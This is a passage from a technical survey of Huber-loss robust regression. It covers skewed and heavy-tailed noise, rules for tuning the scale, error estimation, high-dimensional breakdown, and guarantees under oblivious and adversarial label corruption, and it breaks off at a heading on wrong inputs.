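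Loh gets the upper limit by splitting the squared labels into groups, averaging each group and doubling the median of the averages. A few extreme labels cannot inflate this limit on the variance. But the comparisons still require C and k, and the guarantee concerns an upper bound, which may be far from the actual error. The outliers also contribute to the noise level σ*. If 10 per cent of the noise has variance 100 and the rest has variance 1, then 3σ* is 9.9, about one standard deviation of the outliers, so most of them lie within the quadratic part of the loss. The median absolute deviation gives a scale of about 1.5 for the same data.

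### What skewed noise does to a fixed scale

Symmetry is a strong assumption for prices, waiting times or insurance claims, where large errors occur mostly on one side. Suppose the noise is an exponential variable with mean 1, shifted down by 1 so that its mean is 0. Most values are slightly negative and a few are large and positive. If the model has an intercept and the noise is independent of the inputs, the skew shifts only the intercept.

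The squared loss fits the mean, so its shift is 0. The absolute loss fits the median, which is log 2 − 1 = −0.31. For the Huber loss with a of about 0.8 or more, only the upper cap matters, because no residual is low enough to reach the lower one. The balance of pulls at a shift of −b is then

b = e^(−(1 + a − b)).

The left side is the average residual before capping, and the right side is the average amount the cap removes. At a = 1 the solution is b = 0.159, since e^(−1.841) = 0.159. For an intercept-only model, the next table adds the asymptotic variance V and the mean squared error of the intercept, b² + V/n.

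| Huber scale a | Shift | V | Error, n = 100 | Error, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (absolute loss) | −0.307 | 1.00 | 0.104 | 0.0952 |
| 1 | −0.159 | 0.55 | 0.031 | 0.0257 |
| 1.345 | −0.107 | 0.64 | 0.018 | 0.0120 |
| 2 | −0.052 | 0.77 | 0.0104 | 0.0035 |
| 3 | −0.019 | 0.88 | 0.0092 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | −0.002 | 0.98 | 0.0098 | 0.00098 |
| infinite (squared loss) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0100 | 0.00100 |

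The Huber fit with a = 1 has little more than half the variance of the mean, and it is more accurate with fewer than about 18 observations. With more data, the mean is more accurate because the Huber fit's shift outweighs its lower variance. The best scale is about 2.9 for 100 observations, where the gain over the squared loss is 8 per cent, and about 4.6 for 1,000, where the gain is 2 per cent.

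Feng and Wu (2020), in *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression*, prove the corresponding result for general functions instead of straight lines. Their target is the conditional mean, the average label for a given input. With a fixed scale and enough data, the Huber fit reaches the lowest possible average Huber loss, but the function that achieves it need not be the conditional mean. In their counterexample, half of the noise lies above −1/4 and falls off exponentially at rate 1, and the other half lies below and falls off at rate 2. The noise has mean zero, but for every fixed scale a, the function with the lowest average Huber loss is the conditional mean plus a nonzero constant. The constant that balances the pulls is −0.12 for a = 1 and −0.25 for the absolute loss.

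Feng and Wu also plot a fit with a = 0.01 that stays above the conditional mean. But the noise mixture they give for that plot is symmetric and could not produce such a gap, so the counterexample is better evidence than the plot.

If the spread of skewed noise depends on the input, the slope changes too. Suppose the noise in house prices is the centred exponential multiplied by the size of the house. The absolute loss then fits a line whose slope is 0.31 too low.

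### A scale that grows with the sample

Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017), in *Adaptive Huber Regression*, let a grow with n, so that the shift vanishes while the loss still limits the largest residuals. They assume that the noise has mean zero for every input. It may be skewed, and its spread may vary with the input. If its variance is at most σ², the rule is

a = σ √(n/t),

where t sets the confidence level. The bias of the fit is at most a constant times σ²/a, and the total error in the weights is at most a constant times σ√(dt/n), with probability at least 1 − (2d + 1)e^(−t). Their theorem treats the inputs as fixed and needs n to exceed a multiple of d²t. For random inputs, a multiple of d + t is enough.

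Huber loss with a growing scale improves on least squares in the rare samples that produce large errors. When the noise has only a finite variance, the probability that the least-squares estimate is off by more than x standard errors may fall as slowly as 1/x². For the Huber estimate with a growing scale, this probability falls exponentially in x², for x up to a limit that depends on n.

The rule also works for noise with infinite variance if the average of |noise|^(1+δ) is finite for some δ between 0 and 1. The scale must then grow faster, like n^(1/(1+δ)), and the error falls more slowly, like n^(−δ/(1+δ)). For δ = 0.5 this is n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for finite variance. Sun and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no other method has a faster rate for all noise of this kind.

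Feng and Wu reach similar scales for general functions. They show that replacing the squared loss with the Huber loss changes the excess error by at most a constant times a^(−δ). A larger scale a reduces this bias but weakens the control over random error, and balancing the two determines how fast the scale should grow with the sample size n. When the variance is finite and the class of functions is simple, this rate is again close to √n.

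In practice σ is unknown. Sun and colleagues use the ordinary standard deviation of the labels, set t = log n, and multiply by a factor of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 that they choose by cross-validation. (Their practical formula for the accompanying penalty has n/t where their theorem has t/n. The penalty should shrink as the data grow.) In 100 simulations with 100 examples and 5 weights, the average distance from the true weights was:

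| Noise | Growing-scale Huber | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.566 | 0.567 |
| Student's t, 1.5 degrees of freedom | 0.806 | 1.355 |
| Log-normal (skewed) | 3.917 | 8.529 |

A scale that grows with the sample size gives weaker protection against a fixed share of outliers. Suppose the clean noise has a known standard deviation of σ = 1 and 10 per cent of labels lie far above the truth. With t = log n, the scale a is 4.7 for 100 examples and 33 for 10,000. If the outliers' residuals stay above a, they shift the fit by a/9, which is 0.5 in the smaller sample and 3.7 in the larger, so more data make the fit worse. On the surveyor's ten numbers, with σ set to the standard deviation of the labels, the three factors give fits of 13.1, 16.3 and 19.0, the last of which is the mean.

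This doesn't contradict the theorems, because Sun and colleagues define robustness as stability under heavy-tailed noise and explicitly distinguish it from Huber's contamination model. They estimate the mean of the labels as they occur. With corrupted labels, that mean is the true function multiplied by the target slope, which is 0.70 in the example with 30 per cent unrelated labels. A growing scale is therefore right for predicting more labels of the same kind, but the best scale for recovering the clean function shrinks as data accumulate.

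### Cross-validation

Cross-validation splits the data into, say, ten parts. For each candidate scale and penalty, it fits the model to nine parts, measures the error on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The user keeps the scale and penalty with the lowest average error. The method assumes that the examples are independent but needs no formula for the noise. However, its choice depends on the error measure and on the held-out labels, which may also be corrupted.

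The scale and the penalty have to be tuned together, because a smaller scale also reduces the influence of the data relative to the penalty. Bellec (2020), in *Out-of-sample error estimation for M-estimators with convex penalty*, tried 144 combinations of scale and penalty on simulated data with 1,001 examples, 1,000 weights and noise of infinite variance. The penalty was proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. As the scale rose from 0.1 to 2.6, the best penalty rose about 17-fold. With the best penalty at each scale, the choice of scale hardly mattered in this simulation, and the clean-function error stayed between 1.25 and 1.44. But the largest scale with the smallest penalty gave an error of 21.6, and the smallest scale with a large penalty gave 10.0, the same as a model whose weights are all zero.

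In the example at the start of this section, tuning the Huber scale a first and the penalty λ second works worse than tuning them jointly. A user who validates on corrupted data without a penalty chooses a = 3.5. Tuning λ afterwards lowers the excess corrupted-test error from 0.023 to about 0.020. A joint search gives a ≈ 1 and λ ≈ 12, with an excess error of about 0.014. The smaller scale reduces the scatter, and the penalty lowers the slope to the value that best fits the corrupted labels.

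Validation on clean labels leads to different settings:

| Validation labels | Chosen a | Chosen λ | Slope | Clean-function error | Excess corrupted-test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, no penalty allowed | 3.5 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.095 | 0.023 |
| Corrupted, joint search | 1 | 12 | 0.68 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Clean | 0.5 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.045 | 0.040 |

The joint search on corrupted labels selects a scale a that looks suitably robust, but the resulting fit has a clean-function error as high as that of unpenalised least squares. The harm comes from the penalty, so someone who inspected only a would not notice it.

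All three rows use squared error as the score. Scoring by absolute error would make validation less sensitive to a few extreme held-out labels, but it would also change the target from the mean to the median. With the centred exponential noise, absolute error would favour a scale near zero, and the shift of −0.31 would remain at every sample size.

### Estimating the error without held-out data

Holding out data is expensive when examples are scarce, and the held-out labels contain the same noise as the rest. Bellec and Koriyama (2023), in *Error estimation and adaptive tuning for unregularized robust M-estimator*, estimate the clean-function error from the training residuals alone. For a Huber fit without a penalty, the estimate is

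R̂ = d × (sum of ψ(rᵢ)²) / (n_in − d)²,

where n_in is the number of residuals within a. This is the variance formula V/α with observed quantities in place of averages over the noise. The one change is the subtraction of d, which corrects for the fact that the fit has already adapted to these labels. With 1,000 examples, 100 weights, 800 residuals within a and a mean squared pull of 0.7, the estimate is 100 × 700/700² = 0.14. (The formula in the paper's simulation section omits the subtraction, which would give 0.11.)

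The user computes R̂ for a grid of scales and takes the lowest. Bellec and Koriyama prove that, on a fine enough grid within a fixed interval, the resulting error converges to the lowest that any scale in the interval can achieve. Earlier guarantees, including Loh's, allow the error to be a constant factor above the best. The conditions are:

- The inputs are Gaussian, with any correlations.
- The noise is independent of the inputs. It may have infinite variance, but the proof requires it to contain a smooth component.
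- The number of examples exceeds the number of weights, and both grow in proportion.

In their simulations, with 4,000 examples, 1,200 weights and noise of infinite variance, the scale with the lowest R̂ had nearly the same error as the best scale on the grid.

Bellec's earlier paper covers penalised fits. For the ridge penalty and inputs like those in the central model, the estimate becomes

R̂ = [(2D − d) × (sum of ψ(rᵢ)²) + dλ²‖ŵ‖²] / (n_in − D)²,

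where ŵ are the fitted weights and D is the effective number of weights. D equals d without a penalty and falls as λ rises. For general inputs the formula also requires their covariance matrix. Bellec and Shen (2021), in *Derivatives and residual distribution of regularized M-estimators with application to adaptive tuning*, give a criterion for choosing the settings that requires neither this matrix nor the noise distribution.

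The estimate becomes unreliable when n_in is close to D, since the denominator is then almost zero. This happens when the scale is so small that the fit treats most labels as outliers. In Bellec's grid, the fit with the smallest scale and smallest penalty had an estimated error of 2.51 and a true error of 1.37.

Independent noise is the condition that matters most for corrupted labels. It holds when β = 1. For any other slope, the error in a corrupted label includes (β − 1)y*, which depends on the input. The fixed-point equations of the previous section show that R̂ for an unpenalised fit then converges to the scatter alone and misses the bias (1 − c)². In the example with 100 examples per weight and a = 1, R̂ would be 0.018, far below the clean-function error of 0.048. Minimising it would still lead to a scale slightly above 1, which happens to be a reasonable choice there.

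## When there are few observations per parameter

The classical rules for the Huber scale, and the minimax theorem behind them, assume many examples per weight. With only two or three, the error in the fit can be as large as the noise in the labels, and this changes which loss is best. Suppose again that corrupted labels differ from the rest only in being noisier (β = 1), and that there is no ridge penalty.

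### How the fit's own error hides the outliers

The residual of a held-out example is the noise in its label plus a Gaussian prediction error, whose variance is the clean-function error E. The residuals look like the noise when E is small and more like a Gaussian as E grows, whatever the noise distribution.

Suppose 10 per cent of the labels have noise of variance 25 and the rest have noise of variance 1. The average noise variance is 3.4, so least squares has E = 3.4/(α − 1). With unlimited data, a label with a residual of 4 has a 98 per cent probability of being an outlier. At two examples per weight (α = 2), E is 3.4 and the residuals of clean labels have a variance of 4.4. A label with a residual of 4 then has only a 17 per cent probability of being an outlier, so a robust loss that limits the influence of such labels would mostly be limiting clean ones.

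### Double-exponential noise

The absolute loss is the maximum-likelihood choice for double-exponential noise, whose density is e^(−|x|)/2. Classical theory makes it the best loss for such noise, with half the variance of least squares. Noureddine El Karoui, Derek Bean, Peter Bickel, Chinghway Lim and Bin Yu showed in 2013 that this fails when d is a sizeable share of n. Yu's lecture *Stability* (2013) gives their two equations. For the absolute loss they reduce to:

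- Choose Σ so that a share 1/α of the held-out residuals r₀ lies between −Σ and Σ.
- The clean-function error is then E = α × the average of min(r₀², Σ²).

Since r₀ contains an error of variance E, we have to solve for E and Σ together. The noise has variance 2, so E = 2/(α − 1) for the squared loss.

| Examples per weight α | d/n | E, squared loss | E, absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
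| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

The squared loss has the lower error once d/n exceeds about 0.3. Simulations agreed closely with the equations, including some with inputs from a brain-imaging experiment. When maximum likelihood does badly in high dimensions, the usual remedy is a penalty, which reduces variance but adds some bias. Here least squares has less variance without any bias. However, the result depends on inputs that vary randomly in every direction, and *Stability* notes that the argument does not apply to fixed orthogonal designs.

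Neither loss is the best one at these ratios. Bean (2013), in *High-dimensional regression*, gives the loss with the lowest error for each noise density and each α. An equivalent way to write it is

ρ(r) = the maximum over r₀ of −E log g(r₀) − (r₀ − r)²/2,

where g is the density of the held-out residuals. The first term is the maximum-likelihood loss for the residuals after the fit's error has blurred them. The second corrects for the difference between a training residual r and a held-out one. The error E solves αE × I(g) = 1. Here I(g) is the Fisher information of g, a measure of how precisely one observation locates the centre of a distribution; its reciprocal is the lowest attainable asymptotic variance.

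For Gaussian noise, this formula gives the squared loss at every α. For double-exponential noise, it gives a curve that is rounded at the bottom and straight at the sides, much like a Huber loss. As α grows, the rounded part shrinks to a point, which leaves the absolute loss. At α = 2, Bean finds √E of about 1.35, so E is 1.82, which is 9 per cent below its value for the squared loss and 22 per cent below its value for the absolute loss.

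An analyst must know the noise distribution to use this loss. The optimality proof also requires a log-concave density (one whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere), which excludes the usual mixtures of narrow and wide Gaussians. In *An equivalence between high dimensional Bayes optimal inference and M-estimation*, Advani and Ganguli derive the same losses in another way and extend them to noise that is not simply added to the signal. When the noise and the true weights both have log-concave densities, minimising a suitable convex loss and penalty gives the same error as the Bayes-optimal average over all weight vectors. That average is much harder to compute directly.

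Penalties that set many weights to zero can change which loss does better. *Robustness in sparse linear models* (2015) compares the absolute and squared losses when there are more weights than examples. The absolute loss does better when the number of nonzero weights approaches the number of examples, and the squared loss does better when only a few weights are nonzero. More nonzero weights should increase both the error and the blur, so the blur cannot fully explain this result.

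### When the worst-case variance becomes infinite

In Huber's minimax game, the variance of the Huber fit stays finite for every outlier fraction below 1. Huber once considered this a notable advantage over score functions that fall back to zero. Donoho and Montanari analyzed the same game with a fixed number α > 1 of observations per parameter and found that the advantage disappears.

The reason is a feedback between the error and the residuals. Let the clean noise have variance 1, and let V be the classical worst-case variance of a Huber fit, with every outlier far beyond the cap. At a finite α, the fit's error widens the clean residuals from variance 1 to 1 + E. If the cap widens in proportion, the variance of the fit grows by the same factor, so

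E = (1 + E)V/α, which gives E = V/(α − V).

A larger error widens the residuals, which increases the error further. If V is below α, the error settles at a finite value. Otherwise each round adds at least as much as the one before, and the error grows without bound.

The best scale makes V as small as possible, namely 1/I, where I is the least Fisher information of any noise distribution with outlier fraction ε. The worst-case clean-function error is then 1/(αI − 1). Donoho and Montanari state it as a variance per weight, which in their units is αE:

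worst-case variance = 1/(I − 1/α), and infinite once αI ≤ 1.

For clean Gaussian noise, I is 1 and the formula is the same as for least squares. The next table gives the worst-case clean-function error of the best Huber fit.

| Outlier fraction | α = 100 | α = 10 | α = 5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.013 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| 10% | 0.015 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 2.92 |
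| 20% | 0.021 | 0.26 | 0.69 | infinite |

With two examples per weight, the breakdown comes at ε = 0.1924, or about 19 per cent outliers. With five, the same formula gives about 46 per cent. In his 1972 lectures, Huber mentioned crystallographers' advice to keep more than five observations per parameter, and Donoho and Montanari conclude that this was very good advice.

They also simulated the case α = 2, with 500 examples and 250 weights. The outliers lay at a fixed distance above or below the true value, with equal probability. These are the standard errors per weight:

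| Distance of the outliers | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1875 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.59 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 3.51 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 5.56 |
| 20 | 1.86 | 8.73 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 37.9 |

With 5 per cent of outliers, the standard error levels off at about the formula's value, √3.38 = 1.84. Just below the breakdown point, the formula gives √136.4 = 11.7, less than a third of the simulated 37.9. The small sample is a likely reason. At ε = 0.1875, a set of 500 examples contains 94 outliers on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, and 97 are enough to cross the breakdown point, so more than a third of the simulated data sets would have crossed it. With a few hundred examples, it is therefore safer to stay well below the theoretical limit.

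The equations also show how the best scale changes. If k is the classical minimax scale for the outlier fraction, the best scale at a finite α is

a = k√(1 − 1/(αI)).

With 10 per cent outliers, k is 1.14. The best scale a is 0.96 at α = 5 and 0.58 at α = 2, and it falls to zero at the breakdown point. This scale applies to training residuals, which are smaller than held-out ones. Measured on held-out residuals, the cap widens from 1.14 to 2.26 at α = 2. This is a move towards the squared loss, which blurred residuals favour, even though the smaller a would seem to be a move towards the absolute loss. The data-driven criterion of Bellec and Koriyama makes this adjustment without knowing ε, because it estimates the error at the actual ratio of n to d.

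### Why a tuned Huber loss still needs a ridge penalty

A worst-case error of 1.69 is poor, since always predicting zero gives an error of 1 in the central model. At α = 2, least squares does no better than predicting zero, even on clean labels with noise of variance 1. Adding the best ridge penalty lowers its error to 0.41. No choice of Huber scale can lower the error in this way, because without a penalty the squared loss is already the best convex loss for Gaussian noise.

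A penalty on the weights also prevents the breakdown. Each label's pull is at most a, so the outliers can increase the length of the weight vector only until the penalty balances their combined pull.

Adomaityte and colleagues studied a penalty that is positive but too small. They replaced half of the Gaussian label noise with heavy-tailed noise, fixed λ at 0.001, and plotted the clean-function error against the scale. The curve has two minima, one at a scale near λ and one at a scale of order 1. The minimum near λ is deeper at small α, but the other becomes deeper as α grows, so the best scale jumps from near λ to order 1.

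The first minimum arises because a Huber fit with a small scale a is nearly an absolute-loss fit with penalty λ/a. If a is close to 0.001, that penalty is close to 1. A user who cannot change λ can therefore get a strong penalty by choosing a tiny scale, although this makes the loss less efficient. The stronger penalty helps more than the lost efficiency hurts when there are few examples, but not when there are many. Tuning λ as well makes this tradeoff unnecessary. The first minimum disappears as λ goes to zero.

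In the same analysis, the error of the tuned Huber fit still falls like 1/α when all of the noise has infinite variance, though it starts from a higher level when the tails are heavier. Heavy-tailed inputs can speed up learning, as long as the label noise has finite variance. For example, the squared-loss error falls like 1/α² when each input vector is a Gaussian vector multiplied by its own random factor, and that factor gives the inputs Cauchy tails. A few examples then have huge inputs, and their labels contain far more signal than noise. These results come from the replica method of statistical physics, which is not a proof, but they agree with proven formulas for Gaussian inputs.

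### Noise whose spread depends on the input

The label noise so far had nothing to do with the inputs. The Huber fit tilts in the model of Zhou and colleagues, where the spread of skewed noise depends on a second combination of the inputs. A label there is

x·w* + σ(x·γ)e,

where e is noise with mean zero and σ is a positive function, with the inputs scaled so that no √d is needed. The tilt centres the Huber fit on w* + νγ instead of w*. Their October 2026 analysis gives ν at any fixed α above 1:

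ν = the average of σ′(x·γ)e over the labels whose held-out residual lies within the cap.

For the squared loss, ν is zero because there is no cap and the average runs over all labels. With a cap, ν is still zero if the noise is symmetric, because positive and negative values inside the cap cancel. If the noise is skewed, the cap removes more from one side, so the remaining values may not cancel.

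Zhou and colleagues ran a simulation with 4,000 examples, 500 weights and the standard scale of 1.345. The noise was Gaussian for 90 per cent of the labels and took a single large positive value for the rest. After centring, the clean labels were below zero on average and the outliers far above it, so most labels within the cap were negative. When the spread grew exponentially with x·γ, the estimates of a weight whose true value was zero were biased in the direction the theory predicts. More examples at the same α would not remove this bias. They use the result to build a test for such bias.

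The clean-function error includes this bias as well as the scatter. Without a penalty, the equations imply that at least a fraction 1/α of the held-out residuals lie within the cap. As α falls towards 1, that fraction goes to 1, ν goes to zero, and the Huber fit approaches the least-squares fit, while the scatter grows without bound. A robust loss therefore makes less difference to an unpenalised fit as the number of weights approaches the number of examples.

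### More weights than examples

When there are more parameters than observations (d > n), infinitely many weight vectors generally fit every training label exactly. The squared loss and the Huber loss are both zero only when the residual is zero, so they have the same minimisers, whatever the Huber loss's scale. Which minimiser a user gets depends on the optimisation procedure.

Gradient descent from zero, with small enough steps, leads to the same weights for both losses:

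1. Each step adds a multiple of ψ(rᵢ)xᵢ for every example. Starting from zero, the weights therefore always remain a combination of the training inputs.
2. Both losses are convex and smooth, so the search converges to a minimiser, which passes through every label.
3. Any two weight vectors that pass through every label differ by a vector at right angles to all the training inputs. Only one of them can be a combination of the inputs.
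4. Every other solution is that one plus a part at right angles to it, and is therefore longer. The search ends at the solution with the smallest norm.

The score function affects only the path to this solution. The final fit matches the mistyped labels as exactly as it matches the correct ones.

The path still matters if training stops early. When d is much larger than n, the inputs of different examples are almost at right angles, and each residual shrinks almost independently at the rate ψ(r). Suppose one label is correctly recorded as 1 and another is mistyped as 100, and let time be the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Under the squared loss, both residuals fall to 5 per cent of their starting value by time 3. Under the Huber loss with a = 1.345, the correct label's residual also falls to 5 per cent by then, but the mistyped label's residual is still 96 and enters the quadratic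 part of the loss only at about time 73, so the fit is robust between those times.

A large enough ridge penalty makes the difference permanent. With λ = 0.5 and the same two labels, the squared loss predicts 66.7 for the mistyped example and the Huber loss predicts 2.7. Below λ = 0.014, the residual of the mistyped label falls within the quadratic part of the Huber loss, and the two losses give the same prediction.

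Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated such fits with up to 5,000 weights (d), of which only 20 were nonzero. The basic design had 50 training examples (n). Werner added 100 to between 10 and 50 per cent of the labels and tested on clean data. In double descent, the test error falls, rises to a peak near d = n, and falls again as the model grows. With corrupted labels, the squared-loss error rose from the start, peaked at d = n, and then fell below its values for small models. Werner concludes that the minimum-norm least-squares fit is surprisingly robust and outperforms the robust alternatives when d is large.

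An exact formula for independent Gaussian inputs puts this in proportion. For d above n + 1, the average clean-function error of the minimum-norm fit is

S(1 − n/d) + (sum of the squared label errors)/(d − n − 1),

where S is the variance of the noiseless label, about 20 in the version with Gaussian weights. With 10 per cent of labels corrupted and moderate ordinary noise, the error is about 5,600 at d = 60 and 30 at d = 5,000. A least-squares fit with only 5 weights has an error of about 130, so the second descent is real. But a model that always predicts zero has an error of 20. The extra weights dilute the outliers and the signal alike, and at 5,000 weights the average fit retains only 1 per cent of the true weights. With 200 examples and corruptions of 10,000 instead of 100, the formula gives an error of about 530,000 at d = 4,000. The minimum-norm fit is robust only in comparison with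 its own peak.

The Huber fits in these simulations do not exactly follow the argument for gradient descent. Their training error reached zero only once d was well above n, and at d = 5,000 their test error on corrupted data was higher than that of the minimum-norm fit. Werner remarks that the two fits coincide once the residuals are small, because the Huber loss then equals the squared loss. But this also requires the search to start from zero or another linear combination of the inputs, since every solution that passes through all the labels has a gradient of zero.

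The limit of 100 iterations also cannot explain the gap at d = 5,000, where the search fitted the labels in fewer than ten. A different starting point or update rule is a more likely explanation. The limit may matter for corruptions of size 10,000, because at a = 1.345 gradient descent from zero would need a time of about 7,400 to fit such a label. In the runs with corruptions of that size, when 10 or 25 per cent of labels were corrupted, the Huber test error was still not falling at 4,000 weights.

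## Which kinds of corruption the Huber loss withstands

The exact formulas so far apply to outliers that follow a stated rule. People with real data rarely know the rule, so researchers have also studied what the Huber loss guarantees for every corruption of a given kind. The guarantee weakens as the corruption is allowed to depend on more of the data, and it disappears when the inputs are corrupted as well as the labels.

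### Label errors that have nothing to do with the inputs

The mildest kind is oblivious corruption, in which someone fixes all the label errors in advance, as large as they like, and the inputs are then drawn at random. Labels with β = 1 fit this description, but misfiled labels do not, because their errors include −y*, which depends on the input.

d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, count a label as clean if its error is at most 1 in size. For Gaussian inputs and a Huber scale of 2, they prove that the clean-function error is at most a constant times

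1/[(1 − ε)²α],

as long as the sample ratio α exceeds a constant times 1/(1 − ε)². Nothing in this requires the clean labels to be a majority. If 90 per cent of labels are bad, the fit needs about a hundred times as many examples as it would without them, but its error still goes to zero. The argument compares two forces:

1. Place the fit at the true weights. Each residual is then the error in the label, and each example pulls along its own input with a strength of at most 2. The inputs point in random directions, so the pulls mostly cancel and leave a total of at most about 2√(nd).
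2. Move the fit a distance t away from the true weights. The (1 − ε)n clean labels resist with a force of about (1 − ε)nt. They can do so because their errors are at most 1, so their residuals stay in the quadratic part until the predictions have moved by another 1.
3. The fit settles where the forces balance, at a distance of at most about 2√(d/n)/(1 − ε). The square of this is the bound above.

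The second step works only for small t, which is why the theorem needs a minimum number of examples.

No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Gaussian noise with a large standard deviation σ is a case of oblivious corruption that leaves a fraction 1 − ε ≈ 0.8/σ of the labels with errors below 1. The best possible error for such noise is σ²/α, or about 0.64/[(1 − ε)²α].

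Tsakonas and colleagues showed in 2014 that the Huber loss works in this setting, but their proof needed on the order of d²/(1 − ε)² examples. Ignoring constants, that is a million examples for 100 weights and 10 per cent clean labels, compared with 10,000 for d'Orsi and colleagues. Donoho and Montanari's breakdown formula gives the constant for clean Gaussian noise and the best Huber scale. It is close to π/2 when few labels are clean, so with 10 per cent clean labels the fit needs at least 157 examples per weight. With 1,000 examples per weight, the worst-case error is about 0.19.

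The errors can even all have the same sign, although one-sided errors permanently shifted the surveyor's fit. If we multiply both the input and the label of an example by −1, its residual changes sign, but its Huber loss stays the same because the loss is symmetric. Flipping a random half of the examples this way therefore does not change the fit, but it makes the errors symmetric and leaves Gaussian inputs Gaussian. This does not work for an intercept, whose input must be 1 in every example, and the surveyor's model has only an intercept.

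For inputs that are not Gaussian, d'Orsi and colleagues assume that the errors are symmetric and that no combination of the input columns is concentrated on a few examples. Some condition like the second is unavoidable, because if only five patients took a drug and all five of their labels are wrong, no method can recover the drug's effect.

The same paper gives an even simpler method for independent Gaussian inputs. For each weight, it divides every label by the corresponding input and takes the median of the ratios. It then subtracts the resulting predictions from the labels and repeats the procedure on fresh examples. Its error bound is larger by a factor of log d, but its running time grows in proportion to the size of the data. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) adds penalties to the Huber loss and extends such guarantees to regressions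 with few nonzero weights and to principal component analysis.

Oblivious corruption requires the error to be completely independent of the input. Skewed noise whose spread depends on the input violates this requirement, and it tilts the fit in the way Zhou and colleagues calculated.

### When the clean labels are exact

If the clean labels contain no noise, the problem should be easier, because the true weights fit every clean label exactly. With unlimited computing time, on the order of d/(1 − ε) examples are enough to find those weights. When 1 per cent of labels are clean, this is 100 examples per weight, up to constants. The known fast methods, including the Huber loss, need on the order of d/(1 − ε)² examples, or 10,000 per weight.

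Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, give evidence that fast methods cannot close this gap. Their result covers statistical-query algorithms, which use approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. In the hard case, the errors follow a bell-shaped distribution on a fine, evenly spaced grid. The grid includes zero, so some labels are exactly right, but averages over the data look almost the same as under continuous Gaussian noise, which leaves no exact labels to exploit. To distinguish such data from pure noise, a statistical-query algorithm needs either an enormous number of queries or a precision that corresponds to about √d/(1 − ε)² examples.

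This bound contains √d where the known methods need d. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that d is correct. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that statistical-query bounds can also be too pessimistic, because they require an algorithm to tolerate worst-case errors in every average. For example, such a bound requires p³ samples to recover a signal from a noisy symmetric four-way table with side p, while a fast method succeeds with about p².

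### Labels chosen by an adversary

An adversary who sees the inputs before choosing the bad labels can make all their pulls point the same way. Take one input with a standard Gaussian distribution, clean noise of variance 1 and unlimited data. The adversary wants to raise the weight, so they make the bad labels hugely positive where the input is positive and hugely negative where it is negative. Under the absolute loss, the weight then ends up too high by b, where

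b/√(1 + b²) = ε/(1 − ε).

The bias b is about ε for small outlier fractions and becomes infinite when the fraction reaches one half. An adversary who also chooses which examples to corrupt does more damage, because examples with large inputs have more influence on the fit. The next table gives the bias when 10 per cent of the labels are bad.

| How the bad labels arise | Absolute loss | Huber loss, a = 1.345 |
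|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Random examples, labels chosen to fit the attack | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Examples with the largest inputs, labels chosen to fit the attack | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Under the squared loss, both attacks can move the weight as far as the adversary likes.

If the adversary can choose the examples, every method has some error of this kind. Suppose the true weight is either t or −t. For a given input, the two possible distributions of clean labels overlap heavily when t is small. By changing a share (1/π) arctan t of the labels, an adversary can turn either data set into an equal mixture of the two, and then nobody can tell which weight is the true one. Any estimate is therefore off by at least t in one of the two cases. With a share ε of labels to spend, the adversary can reach

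t = tan(πε),

in units of the noise's standard deviation. This is 0.03 for 1 per cent of bad labels, 0.16 for 5 per cent and 0.32 for 10 per cent. If the bad labels fall on random examples instead, slow methods can in principle do better, as in the 2026 results on input-dependent corruption.

The Huber loss comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. Dalalyan and Thompson (2019), in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator*, study Gaussian inputs and a true model with only s nonzero weights out of p. Up to that factor, the distance between the fitted and true weights is at most a constant times

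σ√(s/n) + σε.

The σ√(s/n) term is the ordinary random error, and the σε term comes from the adversary. Earlier proofs for the same estimator gave σ√ε instead, which is ten times as large at ε = 1 per cent. Those proofs split each residual into an ordinary and a gross part, treated each gross part as one more unknown, and bounded the errors in all the unknowns together. The gross parts are harder to estimate than the weights, so the combined bound was looser than the weights alone required. Dalalyan and Thompson bound the error in the weights separately, which shows that the weaker rate came from the proofs and not from the Huber loss.

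The constants in their main theorem are far from practical. With 1,000 independent inputs, the theorem applies only if the number of bad labels plus nonzero weights is at most about 1.6 per million examples, although a version in the supplement has better constants. It also uses a Huber scale of about ten noise standard deviations for 10,000 examples, far above the usual 1.345. The theorem is good evidence for how the error grows with ε, but weak evidence of how large the error will be in a particular data set.

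Chinot (2019), in *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems*, obtains the same kind of bound for any convex loss whose slope never exceeds a limit L in absolute value. The error is at most the error without outliers plus ALε, where A measures how slowly the average loss rises around its minimum. L equals a for the Huber loss and 1 for the absolute loss. The slope of the squared loss has no limit, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

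For mean estimation, *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function* (2021) puts the outliers' contribution to the error at 8aε, for outlier fractions ε of up to 1 in 32. At 3 per cent this is 0.24a, but distant outliers on one side shift a single constant fitted with the Huber loss by only about 0.03a. Simulations in *Outlier-robust sparse/low-rank least-squares regression and robust matrix completion* (2020) also show an error that grows roughly in proportion to ε. They use a sorted Huber loss, in which the penalty for a gross error depends on its rank among the others, and which sometimes outperformed the ordinary Huber loss.

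### Wrong inputs

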